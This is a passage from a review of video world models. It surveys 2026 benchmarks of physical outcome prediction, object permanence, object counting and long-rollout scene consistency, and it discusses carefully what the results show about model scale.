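| Outcomes swapped, or a few other wrong answers | 42 | 55 |
| At least one video unclear | 237 | 38 |
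| Judges disagreed | 454 | 338 |

*The Flip Test* reports that models showed the same outcome for both pictures in 89 percent of simulated pairs and 72 percent of real ones, excluding unclear videos and disagreements. As a share of all pairs, the figures are 52 and 55 percent. Even among clearly judged pairs, the best score is only 10 percent on simulated pairs and 34 percent on real ones.

The judges make mistakes. When the researchers labelled 600 videos by hand, one judge's labels matched theirs for 79 percent of the videos. Errors at that rate could move a model a few places up or down the table, but a model that scored 5 percent would still have done poorly.

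Scores below 25 percent can result from a strong bias toward one outcome in each type of scene, so they don't show that the models are worse than a coin flip at telling the pictures apart. Suppose a model ignores the difference between the pictures and makes the box fall with probability p each time. It gets both outcomes right with probability p(1 − p), which is 25 percent if p is 0.5 but only 9 percent if p is 0.9.

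A model that ignored the difference within a pair would swap the outcomes about as often as it got both right. On simulated pairs, the models got both outcomes right 60 times and swapped them 42 times, a gap that could be due to chance. On real pairs, they got both right 307 times and swapped them 55 times, so they were clearly using something in the pictures.

Some of the real pairs may be easier because the difference within each pair is familiar. For example, one task shows a brush with or without paint on it, and another shows a small or large cup held over a second cup. The models solved an average of 52.7 percent of the cup pairs but only 4.5 percent of the pairs with an object at the edge of a table.

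#### Do the models react to the right changes?

A model could solve some pairs because it reacts to any change in the picture. To test for this, FlipTest includes groups of four simulated scenes with margins of −3δ, −δ, +δ and +3δ. The scenes are equally far apart, but only the middle step crosses the boundary. The selective sensitivity is

SS = (how often the prediction changes on the middle step) − (how often it changes on the outer steps).

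The score is zero for a model that never changes its prediction and, on average, for one that changes it at random. The 11 video models scored between −0.07 and +0.07, and no score differed reliably from zero. The vision-language model Gemini 3.6 Flash, which answered in words, changed its answer on 61 percent of the middle steps and 15 percent of the outer ones, for a score of +0.46.

The hardest part of the benchmark tests each of 16 simulated scenes at 30 margins, or distances from the boundary between an event happening and not happening. A good model should switch from one outcome to the other near a margin of zero. The three video models tested showed the event about equally often on both sides of the boundary, even in the scenes furthest from it. Imprecise distance estimates alone are unlikely to explain this, since a model with that problem should still do better on clear cases.

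There is only one video for each starting picture, so a single pair is weak evidence of how often a model would produce each outcome. This matters less for the selective sensitivity and the 30-step test, which pool many scenes. But both use only simulated scenes, so they do not show that the models are equally insensitive in real ones.

### Where the models go wrong

One possible explanation is that the pictures contain too little detail. Kang and colleagues raised this problem two years earlier. In their low-resolution videos, a difference of about one pixel could determine whether a ball fitted through a gap, and they concluded that video alone may not be enough to model physics accurately.

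*The Flip Test* rules this out for most of its scenes. Gemini 4 Argon, another vision-language model, solved 87.3 percent of the real pairs by looking at the pictures and answering in words. In the 30-step test it was right 74.2 percent of the time, and most of its errors were close to the boundary. When it could write programs to measure the pictures, it solved 93.3 percent of the real pairs and made three errors on the 480 pictures in the 30-step test. Measuring a picture this way typically took about ten minutes.

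The researchers also had the model rebuild scenes in a physics simulator. This changed its prediction in only 4 of 761 cases, so the model's difficulty was in measuring the scene rather than working out what would follow.

They then tested whether the video models could generate the right outcome when the prompt described it. The average score of the best model, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1, across real and simulated pairs rose from 18.3 to 73.7 percent. Two judges scored the first test and one scored the second, but this accounts for little of the difference. With one judge, the model's original score on real pairs would have been 34.7 percent instead of 31.3 percent, still far below the 86.7 percent it scored when given the outcome. On simulated pairs it reached only 60.7 percent with the outcome given, so it also has trouble generating the event.

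*The Flip Test* concludes that video models fail mainly because they do not extract the state of the scene from the picture. The evidence shows that the picture contains the information and that the models can often generate the right event, but it doesn't show that they fail to detect the overhang. A model might represent the overhang internally without using it when it generates the fall. Distinguishing between these explanations requires tests of the model's activations, such as those in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026).

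The prompt may also contribute to the errors, because both pictures in a pair come with the same text, which mentions both outcomes. Video generators usually train on captions that describe what happens in the clip, so the word "falls" may lead a model to show a fall for both pictures. In one simulated box pair, six of the 11 models made the box fall both times. Such an effect would also explain why stating the right outcome helps so much. Repeating the test with a prompt that mentions neither outcome would show how much the wording matters.

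### What FlipTest says about scale

*The Flip Test* concludes that larger scale brings "negligible gains", mostly from a comparison of three NVIDIA models. Cosmos-Predict2.5 averaged 10.3 percent, Cosmos3-Nano 10.7 percent and Cosmos3-Super 13.7 percent. This comparison doesn't isolate scale, because Cosmos-Predict2.5 belongs to an earlier generation and the study doesn't give the models' sizes, training video or compute. Nano and Super are a better comparison because they are from the same generation. Super solved 41 of the 300 pairs and Nano solved 32. The nine-pair difference came entirely from the real scenes and is small enough to be chance, though scale could also have caused it.

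Larger models tended to do better on a different test. *YoCausal* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of loss comparison as Yuan and colleagues to measure how often 13 open video generators had a higher error on a real video played backward than on the original. Since a model might just have learned which way things usually move, *YoCausal* also checked whether the backward error was higher more often for videos with a clear cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, than for videos without one, such as a car driving along a road. Larger models tended to rank higher on the two measures combined (rank correlation 0.66). Newer models also ranked higher, and the models differed in design and training video, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale either. People still did better than the models overall.

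Both results may be right. A model may learn that vases do not reassemble themselves without being able to tell whether a particular box will fall. The direction of time is the same in every video, so a model can learn it from almost any footage. Precise balance affects the outcome only in scenes close to a tipping point, and a model needs to see similar scenes of this kind with different outcomes to learn what causes the difference.

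Ordinary video may rarely provide such close comparisons. *The Flip Test* suggests training models on minimal pairs, or showing them a solved pair from another scene before they make a prediction. The researchers have not tried either idea. If training on pairs worked, it would support the view that models need better-chosen data. Comparing models of different sizes could then show whether scale also helps.

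*The Flip Test* lists as a limitation that its benchmark covers mostly rigid objects, shown in a single starting image, with one factor deciding the outcome. Real events often depend on several factors that change over time. A longer opening clip could also help a model by showing how objects are moving, although the boxes and stacks in FlipTest start at rest. The results are strong evidence that current video models do not reliably identify the deciding factor in such scenes, but they provide little evidence about whether larger models would.

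### Accidents that become routine events

Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, ran a similar test on real footage of accidents. They collected 1,487 clips of people falling, spilling things or making cooking mistakes, and cut each one at the moment the accident became unavoidable. Video models then continued the clips. Human reviewers checked a subset and found that the four models showed the same event as the real video in 6.8 to 14.0 percent of the cases the reviewers could decide. The researchers say the models tend to return the scene to a routine activity, so a child who has begun to stumble might keep running.

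The commercial model Wan-2.7 did much better when its prompt included a warning from a separate AI system, which watched the clip up to the cut and described the accident it expected. With this warning, Wan-2.7 matched the real event in 62.2 percent of cases, while the other three models did so in 9.3 to 19.4 percent. The figure for Wan-2.7 is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 46 to 78 percent, and an AI judge that agreed poorly with the human reviewers put it at only 13.2 percent. Some models also used very little footage. Cosmos3-Super, for example, used only the last fifth of a second before the cut.

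## Hidden objects and object counts

Few videos show a box balanced almost exactly on the edge of a desk, so models unsurprisingly learn little about that case. But objects pass behind one another in nearly every video, and three cups on a tray remain three cups unless someone adds or removes one. If more video is enough to teach a model physics, the first things it learns should include that hidden objects still exist and that the number of objects doesn't change on its own. Both require the model to keep track of a stable set of objects, including ones that are out of sight.

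### What infants expect of hidden objects

The psychologist Jean Piaget thought children develop object permanence gradually, by acting on things. He judged this largely by whether a baby searched for a hidden toy, but a baby may know where the toy is and still be unable to plan the search.

In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman used a test that required no reaching. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The researchers then put a box in its path. In the possible event, the screen swung up, hid the box and stopped against it. In the impossible event, it kept going through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, which suggests that they expected the box to still be there. This method, called violation of expectation, treats longer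 looking as a sign of surprise. Later experiments found the same expectation at 3.5 months, according to the review in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

Karen Wynn extended the method to numbers in 1992. Infants saw a doll on a small stage. A screen then hid it, and a hand put a second doll behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if there was only one doll than if there were two. To expect two, an infant has to know both that the first doll is still there and that another has been added.

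Looking time can mislead, however. A screen that swings all the way round moves more than one that stops halfway, and some critics argued that the infants simply preferred the extra movement. Tests of models have the same weakness. In *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) showed magic tricks to V-JEPA 2, Meta's latent-prediction model. Its prediction error followed the amount of motion in the picture, not the moments people rated as surprising.

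Researchers have adapted violation of expectation to models in three ways. The method closest to the original compares a model's prediction error on a possible video with its error on an impossible one, as IntPhys and IntPhys 2 do. A second examines what the model predicts for the hidden part of the picture. In the third, the model generates what happens next, and people or another AI system judge the result.

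The error comparison has given contradictory results. On the original IntPhys, the best published scores are 87.2 percent for V-JEPA 2 and 85.4 percent for Cosmos-Predict1-4B, a generator that predicts compressed video piece by piece. Predicting abstract vectors therefore gave V-JEPA 2 little advantage. On the harder IntPhys 2, from 2025, Xie and Alanwar found that V-JEPA 2 scored between 52.8 and 54.0 percent, depending on how much video it received first. This is close to guessing, as Su and colleagues had also found. IntPhys 2 also tests solidity, continuous motion and whether objects keep their properties, so a low overall score doesn't show which of these the model fails to understand.

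### How long a hidden ball lasts

Xie and Alanwar examined the predictions directly. They made simple animated scenes in which a ball moves along a strip of the picture, then hid the strip from V-JEPA 2 while leaving everything else visible. The model predicted vectors for the hidden strip. The researchers compared this prediction, ẑ, with the encoder's vectors for two complete versions of the scene, one in which the ball continues and one in which it vanishes. The prediction counts as "present" if

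‖ẑ − z_present‖₁ < ‖ẑ − z_absent‖₁

that is, if it is closer to the version with the ball. The model makes a prediction for every 0.27 seconds of video, so the test shows when the ball drops out. These are the shares of 60 scenes in which the prediction was closer to the version with the ball:

| Encoder parameters | Moving ball, just hidden | After 0.27 seconds | After 1.07 seconds | Stationary ball, average from 0.53 seconds on |
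|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million | 58% | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| 600 million | 92% | 0% | 3% | 41% |
| 1 billion | 98% | 17% | 3% | 13% |

The stationary ball is the more informative case because the model doesn't have to work out where the ball has gone. A program that copied the last visible frame would score 97 or 98 percent. The middle-sized model did best and the largest did worst, so size didn't consistently help. But the largest model has only about three times as many parameters as the smallest.

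The result depends partly on how the researchers hid the ball. V-JEPA 2 was trained with about 90 percent of each video hidden, but in this test almost everything outside the strip was visible. When the researchers also hid 90 percent of the surroundings, the 600-million-parameter model kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, while the other two models still lost it almost at once. Xie and Alanwar suggest that when the surroundings are visible, the model fills the gap from neighbouring parts of the same frame instead of from earlier frames.

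Some trace of the ball remained, so "lost" is also a little too strong. The model's prediction for the strip still differed from the one it made when there had never been a ball, but the trace was usually too weak to bring the prediction closer to the version with the ball.

In scenes where a box closed over the ball, the encoder had the information the predictor needed. A linear probe on the encoder's activations detected whether the ball was inside with 91 to 100 percent accuracy for 3.5 seconds after the box closed. When Xie and Alanwar applied a probe trained on the encoder to the predictor's output, it detected the ball in 2 percent of scenes after half a second and in none after that.

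VideoMAE, which predicts hidden pixels, did even worse. Its largest version retained information about only the biggest ball, and only for about 0.3 seconds. But the study didn't test latent video diffusion models, which most current video generators use. It also couldn't test closed models such as Google's, because its method requires access to a model's internal activations.

### Knowing which box the ball is in

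To follow a ball behind a screen, a model only has to continue the ball's motion. If someone puts the ball in a box and slides the box across the table, the model has to work out the ball's position from the box's. In the scenes with a moving box, V-JEPA 2 predicted the ball in 5 percent of cases after half a second and in none after two seconds.

Cosmos-Predict1-4B could keep track of a ball in a stationary box, but not in a moving one. Xie and Alanwar measured the probability the model assigned to a ball appearing when the box opened, and compared it with the probability in scenes where the ball had rolled out of the picture just as the box closed. If the model kept track of the ball, it should have assigned a higher probability in scenes where the ball stayed in the box. With a stationary box, it did so in 97 percent of 30 scenes after about one second and in 87 percent after two. With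 a moving box, the figures were 53 and 23 percent.

When the researchers instead compared the moving box with one that had never held a ball, the model seemed to retain information about the ball in at least 90 percent of scenes. It had apparently encoded that there was a ball somewhere, but not that the ball was in the box.

Generated videos show similar mistakes. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a ball is under the front cup of three identical cups on a turntable, which then makes a half turn. The commercial model Seedance 2.5 animated the rotation correctly but then lifted the wrong cup, the one now at the front. In another test, three balls roll into parallel tunnels, and Google's Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 added a fourth.

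Repeated swaps may be a problem for any transformer of a fixed size. The ball's position in a shell game depends on every swap so far, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers to work through them. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) therefore gives a vision-language model a state that it carries through the video. A larger model with more layers could follow more swaps, but still only a limited number. A model that generates video frame by frame runs its network again for each frame, but each run receives the earlier results mainly through the frames, which don't show the hidden ball. The hidden stickers in Guo and colleagues' Rubik's Cube test pose the same difficulty.

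### Changes that happen out of sight

Objects can also change while they are hidden. If someone is filling a glass when a cereal box blocks the view, the glass should be fuller when it reappears. A model that just restored the last visible frame would do well on the stationary ball but fail on the glass.

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026) tests this with a benchmark called STEVO-Bench, which starts a process such as pouring water or melting ice, then blocks the view, dims the light or turns the camera away. The researchers say on the project's page that a proper world model should keep the process going during the interruption. Some models have a memory or a 3D record of the scene, but the researchers note that these strongly favour scenes in which nothing changes. A model with such a record could show a glass at the same water level after the interruption, even though water was still being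 poured into it.

Two other benchmarks test the same ability. *MemoBench* uses 360 clips of objects that disappear midway through a physical process, and finds that models often produce coherent video but have difficulty updating the hidden object's state. WRBench, described in *Benchmarking whether video world models remember off-screen change*, tests 23 models on scenes that the camera leaves and later returns to.

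The WRBench results suggest that better-looking video doesn't reliably predict this ability. Models that kept visible objects in the right places also tended to keep them in the right condition (correlation 0.97), and the same was true for objects that had left the picture and returned (0.94). But a model's consistency with visible objects was only loosely related to its consistency with objects that had returned. Showing a model more of the earlier scene mostly helped it restore what it had already seen, not work out what had changed.

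All three benchmarks use a vision-language model as the judge. *World Observer* (2026) points out that such a judge rates whether an object's return looks natural but can't verify where the object went. The scores are therefore less precise, but a judge that accepts natural-looking mistakes would be more likely to overrate the models than underrate them.

### Does training for permanence carry over?

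If models don't learn permanence from ordinary video, researchers can try to teach it. Xie and Alanwar gave V-JEPA 2's predictor 3,000 steps of extra training on animated scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. They left the encoder unchanged. These are the results for the 600-million-parameter model:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a moving box, same style of scene | 0–5% | 100% |
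| Ball in a box, over natural video backgrounds | Not reported | 85–97% |
| IntPhys | 84.2% | 93.3% |
| IntPhys 2 | 52.8–54.0% | 51.2–54.2% |

The perfect score is unsurprising because the same program made the training and test scenes. The scenes with natural backgrounds are a better test, although the balls and boxes were still animated. The training made no difference on IntPhys 2.

Even the higher IntPhys score isn't good evidence that the model learned object permanence. The score also rose to 94.3 percent after similar training that never required the model to predict a box's hidden contents, and to 93.8 percent after training in which nothing moved. It still rose to 88.7 percent when every object jumped to a random place in each frame, which is the opposite of permanence. Roughly half of the improvement therefore seems to come from adapting to simple animated scenes.

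Xie and Alanwar continued training the smallest V-JEPA 2 model, encoder included, on natural video with the same kind of masking that Meta had used. Afterwards the model kept track of a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, and 2,435 internet-style clips were enough to produce this effect. This shows that latent prediction can teach a model to continue hidden motion. But Meta had already trained the model on 22 million videos, so a shortage of video can't explain why the original model lacked this ability. The researchers don't know which difference between the two training recipes mattered. The retrained model also still lost track of most stationary balls. When they used a different mixture of masks, it kept track of stationary balls but tended to freeze moving ones where they had last been visible.

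In a separate experiment with real hands, researchers digitally added a coin to an open palm before the hand closed. The trained model could distinguish a hand that held a coin from one that had lost it before closing and one that had never held it. This worked for two people who weren't in the training videos, but the test covered only four events. On clips of magicians from another collection, the model only partly separated the three cases. Its IntPhys score also fell to about 30 percent, well below chance, so the training had made the model worse at something else.

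Zhang and colleagues used far more data. They wrote 150 small programs that generate animated scenes, 90 about permanence and 60 about solidity, and made 10,000 clips with each. In a typical clip, the first two and a half seconds set up an event and the next two and a half show what happens. They used these 1.5 million clips to train Cosmos3-Nano, a 16-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, and called the result PWM-WROP.

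The researchers then gave 14 models 300 new clips from the same programs. Twenty people compared pairs of results without knowing which model had made each one. The researchers turned the 361 comparisons into chess-style ratings averaging 1,500. The table shows nine of the models.

| Model | How it uses the opening clip | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | Generates the whole event anew | 1724 |
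| MiniMax H3 | Generates the whole event anew | 1724 |
| PWM-WROP | Continues the clip | 1680 |
| Seedance 2.5 | Generates the whole event anew | 1650 |
| Runway Aleph 2 | Edits the clip | 1518 |
| Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 | Edits the clip | 1493 |
| Grok Imagine | Continues the clip | 1457 |
| Cosmos3 Super | Edits the clip | 1409 |
| MAGI-1 24B | Continues the clip | 1248 |

PWM-WROP leads Grok Imagine, the next-best model that continues clips, by 223 points, which implies that people would prefer it in about 78 percent of comparisons between the two. But the ratings only rank the models and don't measure how often any of them is right. People also judged natural motion and agreement with the prompt, not just permanence. The comparison leaves out the original Cosmos3-Nano, so it doesn't directly measure how much the training helped.

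The results provide little evidence about the effect of model size, because the models differ in design and many companies don't publish their sizes. They are also a poor test of the closed video-editing models, which repaint the opening clip frame by frame and so can't show anything that happens after it ends. Zhang and colleagues conclude that how a model uses the clip explains the ranking better than its size does.

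PWM-WROP ranked first in scenes where a moving screen covers stationary objects, and third both for objects that pass behind something and for objects in containers. It ranked only eighth for collisions, although its training included them. Because the test scenes came from the same 150 programs as the training clips, the study doesn't show whether the training helps with new kinds of scenes.

### Showing the number requested

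Generating the requested number of objects is a separate task from keeping that number constant throughout a video, and early work mostly focused on the first. The 2025 benchmark *Can You Count to Nine?* had people count the objects in generated videos and found that the commercial and open models of the time struggled with numbers up to nine.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Speak*, tested three of Alibaba's Wan models on both tasks. Their benchmark, CountBench, has 210 prompts that ask for one to eight objects of each kind and up to three kinds at once. An object detector counts the objects in the generated frames. Accuracy is how often the count matches the prompt, averaged over frames and kinds of object. Consistency is how often two neighbouring frames have the same count, even if it is wrong. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Count Once, Carry Through*, later tested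 the same three models.

| Model | Accuracy, Sun and colleagues | Accuracy, Ma and colleagues | Consistency, Sun and colleagues | Consistency, Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1, 1.3 billion parameters | 42.3% | 41.1% | 81.2% | 85.3% |
| Wan 2.2, 5 billion | 47.8% | 45.2% | 85.0% | 86.4% |
| Wan 2.1, 14 billion | 53.6% | 54.3% | 83.3% | 84.3% |

Wan 2.2 is a later generation, so the two Wan 2.1 models are the better test of the effect of size. The larger one has about 11 times the parameters, and its accuracy was 11 points higher in one study and 13 in the other. Consistency was nearly the same, 2 points higher for the larger model in one study and 1 point lower in the other. The larger model also generated video at a higher resolution, which may have helped the model or the detector.

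Increasing model size therefore seems to help models produce the requested number of objects, but only slowly. If the error followed a power law through these two sizes, halving it would take roughly 700 to 1,900 times as many parameters. Two points are far too few to establish such a law, and better training data could change the trend.

Sun and colleagues report that the smallest model's accuracy fell from 68.7 percent for two objects to 44.5 percent for three and 11.3 percent for eight. They suggest that getting small numbers right depends more on recognising the kind of object than on counting. They don't break down the larger models' results by object count, so it isn't clear whether model size helps with large numbers or mostly with small ones.

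When a model generates the right number of objects, the number usually stays right for the whole video. Ma and colleagues also tested the smallest Wan model on another benchmark, where its accuracy was 58.2 percent. The number was right in all 81 frames for 55.8 percent of the requested kinds of object, so nearly all the correct frames came from videos that were correct throughout. Most changes in number must therefore have occurred where the model had already failed to show the right number. Some changes may not be real, because a detector can miss an object in one frame and find it in the next.

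### Why models miscount

Sun and colleagues looked for the cause in the smallest model's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each word or part of the video influences the others. In a prompt such as "three cats", the word "cats" mostly affects the areas where the cats will appear, while "three" has a weak effect spread over the picture. This makes some sense, because the number describes the scene as a whole rather than any single cat.

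Compression may make the problem worse, because objects that are close together can merge in the compressed video. Most of the parallel parts of the network's attention, called heads, also treat a group of similar objects, such as several cats, as one region. Only a few heads clearly separate the individual objects.

Another likely cause is the order in which the model generates details. In 30 prompts with the smallest Wan model, Ma and colleagues found that they could best change the number of objects in the first five of 50 generation steps. The attention patterns best indicated the final number at step ten, but by then changes had almost no effect. The model seems to determine the layout before the individual objects are distinct.

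These explanations are plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from one small model. Sun and colleagues argue that more data or a larger model may not be enough, because number words have only a weak effect. But in their results the larger Wan model counts better, so size helps even if it can't solve the problem completely. They also note that retraining would require many videos with exact numbers in their captions, which are hard to produce. If such captions are rare in current training data, adding more of the same video may help less than improving the captions.

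### Correcting the number without retraining

Both groups found ways to improve counting without changing a model's parameters. Sun and colleagues' method, NUMINA, starts generating a video and uses the attention heads that best separate objects to count the regions forming in it. It removes the smallest region if there are too many cats, or copies a region to a free place if there are too few. It then generates the video again, weakening or strengthening the effect of the word "cats" in those places.

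Ma and colleagues' method, OTC, first generates a single frame. It counts the objects, adds or removes some, and counts again to check each change. The corrected frame then guides the rest of the video. This table shows how many percentage points each method added to accuracy on CountBench:

| Model | NUMINA, tested by Sun and colleagues | NUMINA, tested by Ma and colleagues | OTC |
|---|---|---|---|
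| 1.3 billion parameters | 7.4 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| 5 billion | 4.9 | 0.7 | 6.7 |
| 14 billion | 5.5 | 4.3 | 9.4 |

NUMINA helped much less when the other group tested it, so the size of its benefit is uncertain. No independent test of OTC is available. Most of OTC's improvement to the smallest model came from choosing a promising starting noise, and the editing and guidance added only 0.4 points.

A variant of OTC shows how different the two counting tasks are. When Ma and colleagues made the later frames follow the first one in another way, the smallest model's consistency rose to 96.6 percent, but its accuracy was only 39.7 percent, lower than without any correction. Copying from earlier frames can therefore keep the number of objects stable, even when it's wrong, but can't correct it.

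The success of these methods means that a model's size doesn't set a fixed limit on how accurately it can count. Some of the information needed to separate objects is already in the network, and normal generation doesn't make full use of it. But the methods also add a program the model lacks, which counts the objects and compares the count with the number requested. This supports the critics who want an explicit record of the scene, much as predicting the hidden stickers did for the Rubik's Cube.

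Scale still matters with OTC. OTC helped the largest Wan model most, raising its accuracy from 54.3 to 63.7 percent, while the smallest model with OTC reached only 45.7 percent. Larger models may be better at carrying out a correction. Even with OTC, the largest model got the number of objects wrong more than a third of the time.

Ma and colleagues also tested MiniMax H3, a much newer model, which scored 26.7 percent without correction. They used a compressed version that generates video in only 12 steps, so the score is probably a poor measure of the full model. A more detailed prompt alone raised accuracy to 38.2 percent, and OTC raised it to 41.9 percent.

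Neither study scored the leading closed models. Sun and colleagues compared commercial generators only by example. Ma and colleagues showed results from Kling 4.0 Flash, Veo 3, Seedance 2.0 and Meta's Muse Video for a single prompt that asked for five sailboats. The videos had extra boats or the number of boats changed, but one prompt can't show how often this happens. The closest available score for a closed model is Veo 3's 93 percent, with ten attempts, at lining up between one and nine animals. The animals in that test were already in the opening picture, so Veo 3 had to keep their number the same rather than produce the right number from a prompt.

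## Consistency over minutes of generated video

The tests of hidden objects last a few seconds. Someone exploring a generated house, or training a robot in one, needs the kitchen to stay the same for minutes, even if the camera spends most of that time in other rooms. If scale is enough, larger models trained on more video should keep a scene consistent for longer.

### Why long rollouts fail

An autoregressive model trains largely on real footage, which contains few of the mistakes that the model makes when generating video, so it has had little training in correcting them. When it generates a long video, it continues from its own frames, mistakes included, and the errors can grow. If a kitchen comes out slightly too yellow, the next piece of video may come out yellower, and after a minute the walls could be orange.

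The model can also lose access to the start of the video. Genie 3 generates 24 frames per second, or 1,440 per minute. If a user returns to a place after a minute, the model has to refer back to what it generated a minute earlier, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter note that it has to do this several times per second. Many models limit the computation by using only a window of recent frames, called the context. Once the frames that showed the fridge have left the context, the model has to generate the fridge without them.

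Unlike video games, most video generators keep no separate record of objects that they could use to restore them after they leave the frame. Oasis, a 2024 model that imitated Minecraft, generated each frame from the previous one. Willison noted in *Genie 2* that whenever a player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, Oasis lost the player's location and created a new world. A frame of plain sky contains almost no information about the surrounding landscape.

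### How small errors add up

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance per second of making an error that a viewer would notice, and that each second is independent of the others. The chance of an error-free rollout of T seconds is

P(T) = (1 − p)^T

With p = 0.01, about 55 percent of one-minute rollouts would be free of errors, compared with 30 percent at two minutes and 0.2 percent at ten. For 90 percent of two-minute rollouts to be free of errors, p would have to fall to about 0.0009, roughly an eleventh of its original value. If the error rate followed a power law in compute, that would take about 130 times the compute with an exponent of 0.5 and about 190,000 times with an exponent of 0.2. Both exponents are only illustrations.

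Errors usually aren't independent, which can make long rollouts either more or less likely to stay free of errors. Because a model continues from its own mistakes, the risk may rise over time. If it were 1 percent per second in the first minute and 3 percent per second in the next, only 9 percent of rollouts would reach two minutes without an error. But scenes also differ in difficulty. If half of them had no risk and the other half had a risk of 2 percent per second, the average would still start at 1 percent, but 54 percent of rollouts would reach two minutes without an error. A one-minute test therefore can't show how well a model will do over two minutes.

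Some errors also shrink after growing. *WorldRoamBench* (Xu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 interactive models and found that the picture quality of two dipped after about five seconds and then partly recovered.

### Measuring whether a place stays the same

WorldRoamBench is one of three 2026 benchmarks in which the camera leaves a place and comes back. In *WorldProbe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent chooses each camera movement after seeing the latest frames. *LongWM-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the tests with the longest required durations.

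| | WorldRoamBench | WorldProbe | LongWM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2026 | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| Tests | 1,006, including 211 of memory | 164 | 300, including 150 of revisits |
| Length | 10–60 seconds | Up to 180 seconds | 60–180 seconds |
| Models | 12 | 10 | 12 |
| Route | Fixed commands, then the same commands reversed | Chosen by the agent | Fixed commands, with six kinds of route |
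| Comparison | 3D shape of the scene before and after the camera turns back | Frames from nearly the same spot, scored by a VLM | Image features at each return and at the first view |
| Memory scores | 33 to 72 out of 100 (first-person view) | 3.8 to 6.5 out of 10 | 25 to 80 out of 100 |

WorldRoamBench's method has four steps:

1. Software estimates the camera's path from the generated video and finds where the camera actually turned back.
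2. It splits the video there and reconstructs each half as a cloud of points in 3D.
3. It aligns the two clouds.
4. It measures how much of the first cloud reappears in the second, and how much of the second has a match in the first.

The score for what reappears, called retention, is

R = min(1, σ/δ)

Here δ is the average distance from a point in the first cloud to the nearest point in the second. To find σ, the software splits the first cloud randomly in two and measures the same kind of distance between the halves. Dividing by δ adjusts for how coarse each reconstruction is. A score of 1 means any difference is too small to detect with the reconstruction. The reverse comparison gives a second score, A, and the memory score is 2RA/(R + A), which is high only if both are high. A missing fridge lowers R and an extra fridge lowers A. A fridge that turns from white to red would lower neither,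 because the method compares only shape.

### What the benchmarks found

Memory worsened much faster than control. These are WorldRoamBench's average scores for the 12 models in first-person view:

| | Up to 15 seconds | 15–30 seconds | 30–60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following commands | 82.6 | 83.8 | 79.6 |
| Visual quality | 71.9 | 68.1 | 62.2 |
| Memory | 65.4 | 54.5 | 41.3 |

On the longest tests, only Genie 3 and NVIDIA's SANA-WM scored above 60 for memory, and seven models scored below 40. Matrix-Game 3.0, from the Chinese company Skywork, fell from 73 on the shortest tests to 30 on the longest. A model's score on short tests barely predicted how steeply it would decline. But the longer tests use different routes, so elapsed time may not be the only cause of the decline.

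Consistency also depends on the route the camera takes back to a place. In *WorldProbe*, models often kept the rough layout when the camera left briefly and returned the same way, although surface detail changed. When the camera returned from a new direction, they often generated an entirely different scene.

WorldProbe allowed rollouts of up to 180 seconds, but the average rollout lasted between 40 and 60 seconds, depending on the model, and at most 27 percent of any model's rollouts lasted more than a minute. Even so, the content of the frames deteriorated. A VLM rated the scene's geometry, objects and richness from 0 to 10, and the average rating fell at a rate of 0.9 points per minute for the best model and 5.6 for the worst. Ratings tended to fall more slowly for newer models.

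A generated video can look smooth even if the model has poor memory of earlier scenes. In *LongWM-Bench*, NVIDIA's Lyra 2.0 and Skywork's older Matrix-Game 2.0 both scored about 79.4 for keeping the main subject's appearance stable, but when the camera returned to earlier places, Lyra scored 79.8 and Matrix-Game 24.8. For 10 of the 11 models with revisit scores, a place looked more like it did on the previous return than on the first view, which is consistent with the scene drifting a little each time. Model rankings based on this kind of memory score agreed closely with human ratings.

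A consistent video must keep the scene the same while continuing processes such as a river flowing or ice melting. LongWM-Bench scores these continuing processes separately. The best of the 12 models got 35.7 out of 100, and eight scored below 20.

Models also struggled to treat walls as solid. WorldRoamBench's first-person tests measured whether models handled collisions and gravity properly and kept the camera from passing through solid objects. Genie 3 scored 61.5 out of 100 and Alibaba's Happy Oyster 45.5, while every open model scored below 8. Xu and colleagues also noticed that Genie 3 let the camera through walls less often when a held object, such as a cup or a weapon, was visible, although this should not affect whether a wall is solid. They suggest that the model may partly rely on visual patterns in its training data, which would fit the evidence that models match new scenes to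 familiar ones.

The three benchmarks rank models' memory differently. Matrix-Game 3.0 came second of 10 in WorldProbe, seventh of 12 in WorldRoamBench's first-person tests and ninth of 11 in LongWM-Bench. The benchmarks use different routes, durations and comparisons, so none of these rankings is a general measure of memory.

### Poor memory or poor steering?

A user might ask the model to turn the camera 90 degrees to the left, away from a kitchen window, and then 90 degrees back. If the model turns it only 60 degrees left but the full 90 back, the camera ends up facing 30 degrees to the right of the window. Comparing the first and last frames would then suggest that the window had vanished, even if the model had preserved it perfectly. If the camera barely moves, the same comparison would suggest that the model remembers the scene very well, even though the window may never have left view.

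WorldRoamBench reduces this problem by finding the actual turning point and comparing whole reconstructed scenes instead of single frames. Its routes also cross open ground, so a wall is unlikely to stop the camera. The results show that memory and command following are separate abilities. Ant Group's LingBot-World scored 90.8 for command following and 43.9 for memory, while Genie 3 scored 76.3 and 72.1.

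WorldProbe also relies on where the camera actually went, so a model doesn't lose points for missing a planned return. It selects up to five places at least 3 metres apart and, for each one, compares frames taken within 3 metres and 30 degrees of one another and at least 8 seconds apart.

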